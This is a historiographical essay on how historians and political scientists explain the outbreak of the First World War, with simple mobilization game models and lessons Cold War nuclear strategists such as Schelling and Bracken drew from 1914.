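In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), the political scientist Keir Lieber uses newer research on German war planning to conclude that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate the continent and went to war knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. On his account, they neither misunderstood modern weapons nor attacked for fear that somebody else would move first.

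The German historian Stig Förster collected much of the evidence for this pessimism, and Trachtenberg reviews it in the forum. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would be long and tedious and would exhaust the German people even if they won. Some prewar General Staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French as Schlieffen had planned. In May 1914 Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, asked Moltke what he would do if the attack in the west failed and the Russians came from the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could. Bethmann Hollweg, who can be quoted on both sides of the argument, told the Reichstag in 1913 that nobody could imagine the misery a world war would bring.

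It is less clear how far this gloom spread. Lothar Burchardt, whose research Förster built on, claimed only that some important officers, especially Moltke, were thinking of a war lasting perhaps two years.

Germany also did little to prepare for a long war. It spent about 3.5 percent of its national income on defence and had made few economic preparations. Moltke waited until the last minute to ask Austria-Hungary to send its main force against Russia instead of Serbia, and the Austrians refused. Förster finds this close to irrational. The historian Niall Ferguson has a simpler explanation. Germany could afford a bigger army, but its political system couldn't raise the money, so its leaders believed they were losing the arms race and gambled on war while they still had a chance.

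Ferguson's account explains the pessimism better than Fischer's picture of a confident Germany does. It also weakens the argument that a cult of the offensive misled Berlin, at least in Moltke's case. But either a frightened or an ambitious government could have accepted a long war, so Lieber's evidence about what the planners expected doesn't establish what they wanted.

### Russia's mobilization, 24 to 30 July

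Trachtenberg doesn't believe that Germany set out to start a general war. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* and a longer chapter of 1991, he argued that civilians in every capital made the important decisions for political reasons, not because generals and their schedules forced them to. Russia's mobilization is a good test of this argument because the decisions came one at a time over a week.

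The Russian ministers met on 24 July, the day after the ultimatum reached Belgrade. Sazonov argued that Russia had backed down before and that the other powers would treat it as a country in decline if it did so again. Alexandr Krivoshein, the agriculture minister and the most influential man in the room, said that nobody in Russia wanted war but that concessions would not guarantee peace. The ministers agreed to advise Serbia to accept whatever did not threaten its independence, to ask Vienna for more time, and to stand by Serbia if these efforts failed.

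Russia's ministers knew they were risking war before any troop trains had moved, and several of them thought Russia would do badly in one. The war and navy ministers expected it to remain weaker than its enemies until 1917 or 1918, but were afraid of looking like cowards if they said so publicly. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, took a hard line in official meetings, then tried to let the foreign minister, Sazonov, know through other channels how weak the army was.

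On 25 July the tsar and his ministers approved, but did not yet order, a partial mobilization in the four military districts facing Austria-Hungary. They meant it mainly as a signal, and their officers had not yet told them that it would complicate a general mobilization. Military theorists of the 1920s established that mobilization is irreversible, which makes it a risky signal. Krivopalov (2026), in *The Signaling Function of Nuclear Deterrence and Some Non-Obvious Historical Parallels*, sees similar risks in nuclear signals.

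The government also decided on secret preparatory measures that would let Russia mobilize faster. Trachtenberg thinks the secrecy shows that the Russians understood the danger, since they could have taken harmless measures openly. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended clever negotiations to lull the enemy while the army got ready. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the army's mobilization section, wrote in 1923 that the war was already decided at this point and that the telegrams afterwards were only theatre. Trachtenberg finds this too extreme, since the government had not yet ordered any mobilization and could still have called off the preparations.

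On 26 July, Bethmann Hollweg gave the Russians his first clear warning that preparations aimed at Germany would force it to mobilize, and that mobilization would mean war. Sazonov had now heard the essential part of the German plan from the chancellor, although Jagow's assurance about a partial mobilization conflicted with the warning. This counts against the case for lost control, much of which rests on people not knowing what the plan involved.

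On the 27th Sazonov sounded much milder. He told the German ambassador that the powers should build a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, and that there must be a way to punish Serbia while respecting its sovereignty. At about the same time he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any French pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg can't tell whether Sazonov was sincere or buying time, and is astonished at how little thought any government gave to the possible terms of a settlement.

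Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The same day, Moltke wrote a memorandum for Bethmann Hollweg explaining how he expected the war to spread. Austria-Hungary could not fight Serbia without also mobilizing against Russia. The two would then clash, Germany would have to help its ally, and France would have to help Russia. He predicted a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe". The memorandum is strong evidence that at least some leaders saw the war coming.

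Moltke also complained that Germany's military situation was getting worse every day while its likely enemies prepared. Fischer took the generals' impatience as eagerness to start the war. Trachtenberg, relying on a 1976 study of German intelligence by Ulrich Trumpener, thinks they were reacting to what they had learned about Russia's preparations. The evidence fits Trachtenberg's explanation of the timing, though Moltke had been calling for war since 1912, well before any such reports.

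On 29 July Austria-Hungary shelled Belgrade and Russia ordered partial mobilization. Russia's generals still wanted full mobilization. *Russian mobilization*, a first-person account, explains that if Germany joined the war when Russia had called up only the thirteen corps meant to fight Austria-Hungary, Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and opposite East Prussia. The technical problem was therefore decisive only for people who already expected to fight Germany.

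In another warning to Russia that day, Bethmann Hollweg said that further mobilization would force Germany to mobilize too, and that a European war could then scarcely be avoided. Sazonov assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, which was untrue. According to *The First World War*, a history of the war and the end of the Habsburg monarchy, Sazonov complained to the ambassador that Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight corps, but he did not mention Russia's own thirteen or its Baltic and Black Sea fleets.

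The tsar agreed to general mobilization on the 29th, then changed his mind after a telegram from his cousin the Kaiser. His chief of staff told him that a mobilization could not be stopped. "Stop it all the same," the tsar replied, and they did. This is good evidence that the politicians were still in charge, but the telegrams to the military districts had not gone out, so the tsar was cancelling an order that the army had not yet begun to carry out.

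Bethmann Hollweg made his brief effort to restrain Austria-Hungary that night, after learning of Russia's partial mobilization. Van Evera thinks the same news made Germany decide to attack. But Trachtenberg thinks Berlin had assumed that Russia was bluffing, and that the chancellor tried to avoid war once the mobilization convinced him it wasn't. Copeland and Schuker believe that Germany was going to war in any case and held off mainly so that Russia would get the blame.

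On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov went to see the tsar, who still resisted, saying he did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths. Sazonov persuaded him that Germany had in effect already chosen war and that Russia had to meet it fully armed. The tsar gave in, and Sazonov telephoned the order to the chief of staff, telling him he could now smash his telephone so that the tsar couldn't change his mind again. Sazonov would hardly have said this if he had thought the mobilization could no longer be stopped.

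Schuker does not blame the Russians much for this decision. Their army could have stood on the frontier for several weeks without attacking, and he thinks Bethmann Hollweg knew that Russia could cancel its mobilization. Trachtenberg answers that the Russians knew Germany would not wait to see what they did. He is right about what they knew, since Bethmann Hollweg had warned them twice. But Sazonov may have believed that war was coming whatever he did. In that case he knowingly took a step that would bring war, but thought he was giving up very little chance of peace.

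### Preventive war in Berlin, Paris and St Petersburg

Bethmann Hollweg admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". The military had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. Most historians accept that this reasoning affected German policy in July 1914, though a few deny it. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg asks whether Germany was the only country thinking this way.

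He finds similar talk in Paris. In late 1912 General Édouard de Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, told the Russian military attaché that he would like a war. On 30 July 1914 Castelnau wrote that he had told the government there would never be a better strategic occasion, although he privately thought the army could use another year. That day the Russian attaché noticed "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff. The next day a Bavarian officer saw beaming faces at the war ministry in Berlin. President Raymond Poincaré wrote on 6 August that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation, because Germany would emerge as strong as ever.

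The evidence from St Petersburg is weaker. According to the memoirs of Vladimir Kokovtsov, then prime minister, Sukhomlinov said in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit from starting it soon. But Sukhomlinov did not really believe the army was ready, and Trachtenberg warns against taking the remark at face value. Trachtenberg concludes that few Russian leaders hoped for war, but that most would accept one over Serbia.

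Copeland objects that Trachtenberg has stretched "preventive war" too far. By Copeland's definition, a government that starts a preventive war could have had peace instead. French and Russian leaders in late July thought Germany had already ruled out peace, so they wanted to make sure they fought together instead of separately. They also had a good reason to delay war if they could, since Russia was growing stronger.

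Schuker adds that Castelnau had no say in foreign policy and that the French army had lost its political influence in the Dreyfus affair, the scandal over its wrongful conviction of a Jewish officer for treason. The left had won the elections of spring 1914. France had 41 million people to Germany's 68 million, which made it an unlikely country to start a war for advantage. Stefan Schmidt, the historian who collected much of the French evidence, found no responsible official who proposed using the Balkan crisis for a preventive war.

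These objections are convincing for France and Russia. Even Poincaré's note, which Trachtenberg finds especially revealing, dates from three days after Germany declared war on France, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in July. Castelnau's remarks of 1912 are harder for Copeland to explain, since peace was still possible then, but they are evidence of one general's opinion rather than of government policy.

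Schuker also denies that Germany's own war was truly preventive, because German leaders had no intelligence that Russia planned to attack them once it was stronger. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, thinks their fears were not unreasonable. This disagreement hardly matters for explaining the decision, because leaders can deliberately start a war over a future threat even if they are wrong about it.

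### What is left of "war by timetable"

Trachtenberg, Copeland and Schuker all reject the familiar account, found in Taylor and Tuchman, that mobilization schedules forced statesmen into war, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Leaders gave orders, withdrew them and gave them again. In 1912–13, two great powers had mobilized on their shared border and then demobilized without fighting. Most of the main decision-makers in July 1914 also knew roughly what a Russian general mobilization would lead to.

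But the timetables did set a deadline, because the German war plan left only days to negotiate once Russia mobilized against Germany. Trachtenberg accepts that this cut short diplomacy that might have worked. On 29 July Grey told the Germans that if they agreed to mediation, he could get satisfaction for Austria-Hungary with Russia's consent. On the 31st he was ready to promise that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. By then Berlin had heard about the Russian mobilization. Schuker complains that this concession brings the railway timetables back into the explanation.

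Trachtenberg doesn't think the military measures that cut the negotiations short show that leaders had lost control, because the same measures had started the negotiations. Bethmann Hollweg became interested in a compromise only when Russia's mobilization made him realize that Russia might fight. A threat that carried no risk of war would not have moved him. If the armies had been slower, leaders would have had more time to talk but less reason to give way.

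Civilian leaders also made the crisis somewhat worse because they did not know their own generals' plans. In this respect they did lose control, although better briefings would have fixed the problem.

Historians disagree about whether Bethmann Hollweg thought he had lost control. He told the Prussian ministers on 30 July that all the governments were peaceable, "but control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". Trachtenberg thinks the remark was sincere. Schuker thinks he said it so that it would get back to the Social Democrats, whose support the government needed for a war.

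Scholars disagree about what Germany would have done if the tsar had kept Russia's mobilization partial on 30 July. Fischer was sure Germany would have gone to war anyway, and Copeland's ranking of German preferences suggests the same. Trachtenberg thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently.

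## How deliberate choices can produce a war nobody planned

Governments can cause a war through deliberate decisions even if none of them decided on war. Suppose several governments each take a step that carries some risk of a general war, each for its own reasons and hoping the others will give way. If the others don't, the result can be a war that none of them planned. Many historians and political scientists now hold some version of this view of 1914, which differs from both Fischer's view that leaders chose the war and Lloyd George's that they stumbled into it.

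### What Clark meant by sleepwalkers

The best-known version of this argument is *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), by the Cambridge historian Christopher Clark. Clark starts in Belgrade in 1903, when Serbian officers murdered their king, and asks how the war came about rather than who was guilty of it. On his account, Austria-Hungary and Germany wanted a local war to punish Serbia and knowingly risked a war with Russia. Russia had encouraged Serbian claims against Austria-Hungary and decided to support Serbia whatever the consequences. France urged Russia to stand firm. Clark concludes that all the continental powers risked a general war but none was trying to start one.

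Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* follows ministers, diplomats and monarchs through nearly 700 pages of decisions, and he insists that they could have made different ones. In his conclusion he writes that if there is a smoking gun in the story, every major character is holding one. People who know only the title often miss this and assume that the leaders didn't know what they were doing, and therefore that nobody was responsible. Clark calls the leaders "watchful but unseeing", meaning that they watched their rivals closely but could not picture the war they were about to bring about.

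Clark is partly to blame for the misreading. He calls the leaders of 1914 sleepwalkers, and we don't normally hold sleepwalkers responsible for where they walk. He also calls the outbreak of war a tragedy rather than a crime.

The German edition sold more than 350,000 copies, which alarmed historians who still agreed with Fischer. John Röhl, whom Trachtenberg quotes in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, feared that archival research could not withstand a popular longing for a guilt-free national past. Hans-Ulrich Wehler explained the sales in much the same way. They may both be right about why people bought the book, but its argument could still be correct.

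Wehler also accused Clark of one-sidedly setting aside German evidence, and Volker Ullrich complained that Clark largely ignored the German army's pressure for war. Mombauer argues that Berlin and Vienna deliberately chose war over diplomacy, and that spreading responsibility so widely hides their larger share of it. Vernon Bogdanor points out that Russia accepted Grey's proposal for a four-power conference and offered to take the quarrel to the court of arbitration at The Hague. Austria-Hungary and Germany rejected both. Clark dismissed Grey's efforts as half-hearted, but Bogdanor thinks Grey would have pressed Serbia for concessions and that Russia would have found it hard to object.

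The most damaging of these points are the refusals of mediation, which suggest that Clark distributed responsibility too evenly. They are weaker evidence that anyone planned a general war. A conference might also have prevented a war with Serbia alone, so Austria-Hungary had a good reason to refuse one even if it expected no wider war. According to Verso Books' *Prudence vs Recklessness*, historians disagree less about who began the crisis than about the aims and pressures behind it. Most trace the war to a German bid for world power, although the essay's own view is that Austria-Hungary did more than Germany to start the crisis.

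### Why leaders who foresaw a catastrophe went ahead

The image of sleepwalkers fits some of the leaders badly. Moltke predicted the ruin of European civilization, and Lloyd George expected "armageddon". In *When political leaders choose catastrophe*, the historian William Mulligan (2019) tries to explain why leaders who foresaw this still went to war. He examines, in both 1914 and Brexit, how politicians come to treat a disaster as a reasonable option.

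Some policymakers thought the prospect of disaster was useful. Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's adviser, called his theory *Risikopolitik*, or risk policy. In any crisis some great powers have less at stake than others, and Riezler expected them to back down once a European war became likely. The theory works only if governments agree about who has less at stake. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary thought its survival depended on crushing Serbia, and Russia thought it would stop being a great power if it let that happen, so each waited for the other to back down.

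Leaders also came to see the crisis as a choice between two catastrophes. They expected that giving way would lose them their standing, their allies and eventually their security. Austro-Hungarian leaders thought compromise would bring more Serbian provocations and the slow break-up of the empire. Leaders who believed this could foresee the horrors of war and still prefer it, because they were certain that peace would end badly and thought war might not.

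Many of the steps that made the crisis worse were meant to prevent war. Governments on both sides promised their allies unfailing support to make the other side back down. As war came closer, leaders began to blame their opponents and deny that they themselves could stop it, which Mulligan thinks made the consequences easier to accept. Bethmann Hollweg's remark on 30 July that control had been lost could be an example, whether or not he meant it. If he did, he had less reason to look for ways to stop the war.

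Mulligan notes that most of the key diplomats in 1914 had recent experience settling crises, over Morocco in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912 and 1913. 1914-1918-online points out that the great powers usually settled their crises through conferences and mediation.

Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, say that a good explanation of the war has to show why it broke out in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis. Rival alliances, strategic rivalries and aristocratic societies had all existed for years without producing a general war in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 or 1912–13. Some writers say that there were so many causes in 1914 that war would have come even without one or two of them. If so, war should have come earlier, when most of the same causes were present.

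Mulligan argues that leaders treated July 1914 as a test of their countries' existence. Another possibility is that they had taken similar risks before and this time were unlucky. *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (Zagare, 2009) quotes Bethmann Hollweg's explanation, given in 1915, that Germany had followed "a policy of utmost risk", and that the risk had grown each time. If five successive crises each carry a one in ten chance of war, the chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance of war, even if the crisis that leads to it is no different from the others.

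Levy and Vasquez would not be satisfied with this explanation, because they think different results must come from different causes or from causes combining differently. But if governments keep gambling, one gamble may fail even though it differs little from those that succeeded. The leaders are still responsible for a war that starts this way, since they chose to keep gambling.

### How earlier decisions narrowed later ones

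In a 1990–91 article, the political scientist Jack Levy asked whether the war came from leaders' interests and the constraints on them, or from bad management of the crisis. He concluded that the alliances, the balance of power, leaders' interests and their problems at home had already made war likely when the archduke was shot. Leaders had only a little room to maneuver, and as July went on, they had fewer and fewer ways to avoid war without seriously damaging their interests.

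Levy gives leaders less freedom than Clark does. According to Frank Zagare, a political scientist who uses game theory, Levy also thinks that both Germany and Austria-Hungary preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. Zagare doubts this. Austria-Hungary did avoid mediation, but possibly because it didn't believe Russia would fight. Such a preference on Germany's part is hard to reconcile with the telegrams Bethmann Hollweg sent to the German ambassador in Vienna at the end of July.

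Bethmann Hollweg sent the first telegram at 10:15 p.m. on 28 July. In it he asked Austria-Hungary to accept the Kaiser's idea of halting in Belgrade, but told the German ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back. Fischer thought the chancellor only wanted Russia to get the blame for the war. That makes it harder to explain the two telegrams Bethmann Hollweg sent within five minutes of each other early on 30 July. In one he urged direct talks between Vienna and St. Petersburg, and in the other he called refusing them a serious error and told the ambassador to speak to Berchtold at once. If these telegrams were sincere, he did prefer a negotiated peace by then, but he could no longer obtain one.

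Robert Jervis's *System Effects* (1997) helps to explain how leaders get into such a position. Jervis argues that when actors are closely connected, nobody can do just one thing. A move aimed at one country also affects others. They respond, and their responses change the situation that the first country faces. Many of the effects are indirect, and some take years to appear. Results can therefore differ greatly from what anybody intended, even if everybody acted sensibly at each step. (Charles Perrow's theory of accidents applies a similar idea to industrial plants.)

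In 1890, for example, Germany let a treaty with Russia lapse. Four years later Russia was allied with France, and Germany had to plan for a war on two fronts, which it had not wanted. Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary on 5 July 1914 also had an unintended effect, this time within weeks. Germany meant the promise to make a fast, local war possible, but by 30 July it had helped make Austria-Hungary confident enough to ignore German advice. Zagare thinks Germany had lost control of its ally.

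In his introduction to the 2017 forum with colleagues, Jervis describes teaching the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Occasionally a student asks who put the players in this situation, and Jervis thinks this is a good question to ask about 1914. Germany's behavior in July may have been reasonable for a country surrounded by enemies, but its earlier behavior had helped to surround it. Alternatively, Germany and Austria-Hungary may bear most of the responsibility for July, while others share responsibility for the years before, when Russia pressed forward in the Balkans, which mattered to Russia but were vital to Austria-Hungary, and Britain stood aside.

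Jervis takes much of this from the historian Paul Schroeder, who made a similar point about Napoleon's enemies. Prussia technically started the war of 1806, but its king was timid and wanted only peace. Schroeder thought historians should ask what France had done to make such a man gamble everything on a war.

This method has no natural stopping point, because there is always an earlier move, and every government can find one that somebody else made. It works better for explaining why leaders had poor choices in July 1914 than for excusing the choices they made.

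### A mobilization game

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's efforts to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, even if it has no plans to attack. The rivals then arm or mobilize too, and the first country may end up in more danger than before. Mobilization in 1914 was an especially bad case, because an army assembling to defend itself looks to its neighbors much like one assembling to attack.

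Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of the thinking about nuclear strategy during the Cold War, described the extreme form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. The householder knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the burglar knows that too.

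A simple game shows how two countries' deliberate choices can produce a war neither planned. Each must decide whether to mobilize or hold back without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers mean better results for the country making the choice, and its rival faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival mobilizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Mobilize** | 3 | 1 |

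Both countries like peace best. Mobilizing alone is worth 3, a little less than peace. If both mobilize, the result is probably war. That is worth 1, which is still better than the 0 a country gets if it is caught unprepared.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p, and mobilizing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is therefore better only if 4p is more than 1 + 2p, which requires p to be more than 1/2.

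Two countries that both prefer peace can still go to war, depending on what each expects the other to do. If each thinks the other will probably hold back, both hold back and there is peace. If each thinks the other will probably mobilize, both mobilize, and each then sees the other's mobilization as proof that its suspicion was right.

If being caught unprepared is much worse, so that the 0 becomes −4, holding back is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4. Mobilizing is still worth 1 + 2p, so holding back is better only if p is more than 5/6, or about 83 percent. Each country now needs to trust the other far more, even though neither has become more aggressive. Van Evera thinks the cult of the offensive had this kind of effect in 1914. A general who expects to lose territory with each day's delay, as Joffre did, will worry about even a small chance that the enemy is mobilizing.

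These numbers also make Schelling's burglar easier to understand. Suppose each country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is an aggressor who will mobilize whatever happens. If a country could count on a peaceful rival to hold back, p would be 90 percent and the country would hold back too. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a peaceful rival mobilizes out of nervousness. Then p is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which is just under the threshold, so the country mobilizes. If the rival makes the same calculation, it mobilizes too. Peace is then impossible, even though both countries are peaceful and each thought peace was about 81 percent likely.

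Ambition works differently. Suppose being caught unprepared is again worth 0, but mobilizing alone is worth 5, because a country that gets its army ready first can take something it wants. Holding back is worth 4p, as in the first game, and mobilizing is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Mobilizing is therefore always worth exactly 1 more than holding back, even to a country certain that its rival will hold back, so no amount of trust prevents it.

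This last version is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jervis teaches. Both countries mobilize and get 1, although each would have got 4 if both had held back, so they have lost control of a competition. Germany as Copeland describes it would be an even harder case, because it preferred a continental war to peace.

### How to tell fear from ambition

Fear and ambition can both lead two countries to mobilize and go to war, but they call for different remedies. A frightened country needs reassurance, which its rival can give by letting foreign officers watch its railways or by moving its troops back from the border as France did. It also helps to make delay less dangerous, so that a general who waits too long loses a few miles of ground rather than the war.

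Reassurance doesn't work on an ambitious country, which would gain most from a rival that trusted it. Something has to make mobilizing while its rival doesn't less attractive than peace, such as a clear British warning that Germany would have to fight Britain too. But the same warning may provoke a country that is only afraid, by making it think that its enemies are about to attack. Jervis described this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and also that concessions that calm a frightened country can encourage an aggressor. Defences that are useless for attack, such as fortresses, are among the few things that help with both kinds of country.

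It therefore matters whether a country is frightened or ambitious, and the game suggests how to tell. A frightened country holds back if it expects its rival to hold back, while an ambitious one mobilizes anyway. Both mobilize if they expect their rival to, so their behavior in the last hours of a crisis reveals little. Secrecy is also poor evidence, since both have reasons to hide their preparations.

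In early July, Austria-Hungary and Germany expected Russia to hold back, as the evidence Zagare collects shows. The Kaiser thought the risk of war was small because neither Russia nor France was ready. In mid-July the Italian ambassador in St. Petersburg reported that Austria-Hungary expected Russia to protest but not to use force. As late as 25 July, Jagow still believed that London, Paris and St. Petersburg did not want war. The two governments went ahead with the ultimatum believing this, so fear of an imminent Russian attack can't explain it. They were ambitious about Serbia, but this doesn't prove that they wanted a general war. Austria-Hungary also feared falling apart in the long run, but Russia could not have removed that fear by keeping its army at home.

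Tsar Nicholas looks much more like the frightened player. He called off general mobilization on 29 July after hearing from the Kaiser, and when he approved it the next day, he telegraphed the Kaiser that he had done so because of Austria-Hungary's preparations. Zagare says the tsar wrongly believed that Austria-Hungary had already mobilized against Russia. The telegram isn't the most reliable evidence, since he was justifying the mobilization to a ruler it threatened, but Sazonov's memoirs also mention how much this belief mattered to the tsar. Sazonov doesn't seem to have made much effort to correct the tsar's mistake, so he may have had other reasons for wanting to mobilize.

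The evidence on Bethmann Hollweg is mixed, but he began urging Austria-Hungary to show restraint when he learned that Russia might fight. Someone who wanted a continental war should have welcomed that news, or at least not discouraged his ally. It would help to know how German leaders planned to respond if Russia gave in at the last moment. A record showing that they meant to accept would count strongly against Copeland's argument, while a plan to raise their demands would support it.

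### Confidence that the other side would give way

In the mobilization game, both countries choose once, at the same time, but governments in July 1914 moved in turn and learned from what the others did. The game also leaves out their mistakes that came from neither fear nor a wish for a general war. Zagare's own model allows for such mistakes.

He treats Austria-Hungary and Germany as one player, the challenger, and Russia and France as another, the defender. The challenger first decides whether to accept the status quo or make a demand. The defender can then give in, respond in a limited way or escalate fully. In 1914 this meant standing aside, ordering a partial mobilization or ordering a general one. After a limited response, the challenger can settle or escalate, and if it escalates, the defender must choose again. Neither side knows how far the other is willing to go, so each must guess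 and revise that guess after every move.

Zagare assumes that both sides prefer peace to a general war. He looks for equilibria, combinations of strategies and beliefs in which neither side would gain by acting differently. One of them leads to general war. The challenger makes its demand because it expects the defender to give in. The defender surprises it with a limited response, but the challenger decides that the defender is probably bluffing about going further, and escalates. If that guess is wrong too, the result is a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

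Zagare thinks this is what happened in Vienna. The Russian partial mobilization convinced Bethmann Hollweg that Russia would fight, so he tried to stop. Austria-Hungary's leaders drew the opposite conclusion. On the night of 31 July, after Russia had ordered general mobilization, Conrad telegraphed Moltke that they were still not sure whether Russia was "merely threatening". Zagare concludes that the war was in a sense unintended but in no sense accidental. He says this supports Trachtenberg's view that one can question the theory of an inadvertent war without thinking the worst of German intentions.

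Zagare admits that the model treats Germany and Austria-Hungary as one player, even though his explanation depends on their disagreeing at the critical moment. He also chose the equilibrium that best fits what historians already know, so the model can't be independent evidence that the historians are right. It does show that deliberate choices can lead to a general war even if nobody prefers one.

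The model also suggests why the war would have been hard to prevent. In it, deterrence could work only if Austria-Hungary and Germany believed both that Russia would respond to an attack on Serbia and that it would then be willing to fight a general war. Reassuring them would have made things worse, since they were already too confident. But the most convincing way for Russia to show that it would fight was to mobilize, and the German war plan treated a general Russian mobilization as a reason to attack.

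## What Cold War strategists took from 1914, and whether nuclear crises bore them out

### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. He thought the chance of war was "between one in three and even". In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) allows that this estimate may have been too pessimistic.

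Kennedy read Tuchman's *The Guns of August* in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert recalled him saying that he didn't want anyone to write a similar book about the crisis called *The Missiles of October*. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a well-known book on the crisis, says in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?* (2014) that Kennedy liked to needle colleagues by asking them what had caused the First World War, then giving Bethmann Hollweg's answer, "Ah, if we only knew." Allison also says that at several points in the crisis Kennedy adjusted what he was inclined to do to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914.

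On 27 October, for example, Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to answer such an attack by bombing the battery responsible. Kennedy put off the strike, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

It's hard to know how much Tuchman influenced Kennedy's decision to wait, since he expected a nuclear war to kill a hundred million people and had reason enough to wait without her. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her account of the mobilization timetables mistaken but of considerable value during the crisis. Both could be true, because a book that exaggerates how far plans trapped the leaders of 1914 might still prompt a president to ask what his own plans would commit him to. But the book's influence on Kennedy wouldn't be evidence of whether Tuchman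 was right about 1914.

In 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up the "hot line", a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Thomas Schelling called it "at least a ceremony" that acknowledged the problem.

### Schelling on railways and bombers

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives the most careful account of what nuclear strategists could learn from 1914. Isegoria's *The Worst Military Confrontation* (2026) includes long extracts from it. Mobilization interested Schelling because a country mobilized in much the same way whether it was taking precautions or about to attack, so its enemies could not tell which it was doing. Stopping halfway was also dangerous, because it left the army disorganized while the enemy's army kept moving.

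He asks the reader to imagine that a hundred miles of rough water had separated every country in Europe from its worst enemy. Defenders could have sunk the troopships or met the invaders on the beaches, so no country would have wanted to attack first. Even an aggressor would have had to provoke its opponent into starting the war. Governments with the same ambitions would have had much less reason to hurry.

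Schelling therefore distinguished the strength of a military force from its stability, meaning how safely its owner can wait. If one airplane can destroy 45 on the ground, outnumbering the enemy's airplanes is a modest advantage, but catching them on the ground may be decisive. A confrontation is worst when each side thinks it will win if it goes first and lose if it is slow. This is the mobilization game with a very heavy penalty for being caught unprepared.

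American bombers had a problem much like the Russian army's. When radar warned of an attack, they could escape by taking off, but they then had to fly towards their targets, since circling would waste fuel they might need. If the alarm was false, they all returned at about the same time with tired crews and empty tanks, and for a while they were less ready for war than if they had never left. Both the Soviets and a president who recalled the bombers would know this. Early missiles could have created the same problem, because their refrigerated fuel could not stay in the tanks for long.

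Schelling saw the same danger in civil defense. Shelters work best if people are already inside when the war begins, but an enemy who sees a whole population going underground may conclude that an attack is coming. People also can't stay in shelters forever, so their government would soon have to choose between fighting and sending them home.

Schelling's remedy was to build weapons that could survive a surprise attack. A country can preserve its ability to retaliate by launching on early warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or by hiding and hardening its missiles so that enough of them survive. Leaders who depend on warning have perhaps fifteen minutes to decide whether an ambiguous signal is real. They can take time to check if their missiles would survive an attack. The enemy knows this, so it has less reason to fear a panicky attack and can wait too. Schelling wrote that when both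 sides have such weapons, they can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

The United States replaced its large, exposed Atlas missiles with Minuteman missiles in underground silos and Polaris missiles in submarines. But it made these choices in the late 1950s and early 1960s, before Schelling's book came out, and Schelling traced them to the alarm over Soviet rockets in 1957, so the comparison with 1914 helped to explain the policy more than it caused it.

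Schelling believed some of the history that Trachtenberg later disputed, including the idea that mobilization was very hard to stop once it had begun. But his argument doesn't depend on that idea. If waiting is dangerous, even leaders who fully understand and control events have a reason to attack first.

He also saw a drawback to making crises safer. Governments put pressure on each other by taking risks, and a show of force that carries no risk doesn't impress anyone. Some fear of an unintended war might discourage governments from starting trouble, just as a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful.

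### Bracken, Odom and the owls

By the early 1980s the two superpowers had satellites and computers that could detect each other's preparations almost as they happened. Paul Bracken, a former defense analyst, wrote in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the greatest change in nuclear forces in twenty years had been a "shift from loose to tight coupling". If American sensors picked up a sudden burst of radio traffic between Soviet command posts and missile fields, American forces might raise their alert. Soviet sensors would detect this, and Soviet forces might raise theirs. Bracken called this a mutually reinforcing alert and said it was "precisely what happened in Europe in 1914". A review of his book in *The New York Review of Books* put the time available at two or three days in 1914 and possibly as little as twenty minutes in a nuclear crisis.

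Russian, French and German preparations in late July 1914 did work roughly like this, but "precisely" is too strong, because ministers met and argued between steps and the tsar reversed one of them. Bracken feared that in a nuclear crisis nobody would have time to argue or reverse a step.

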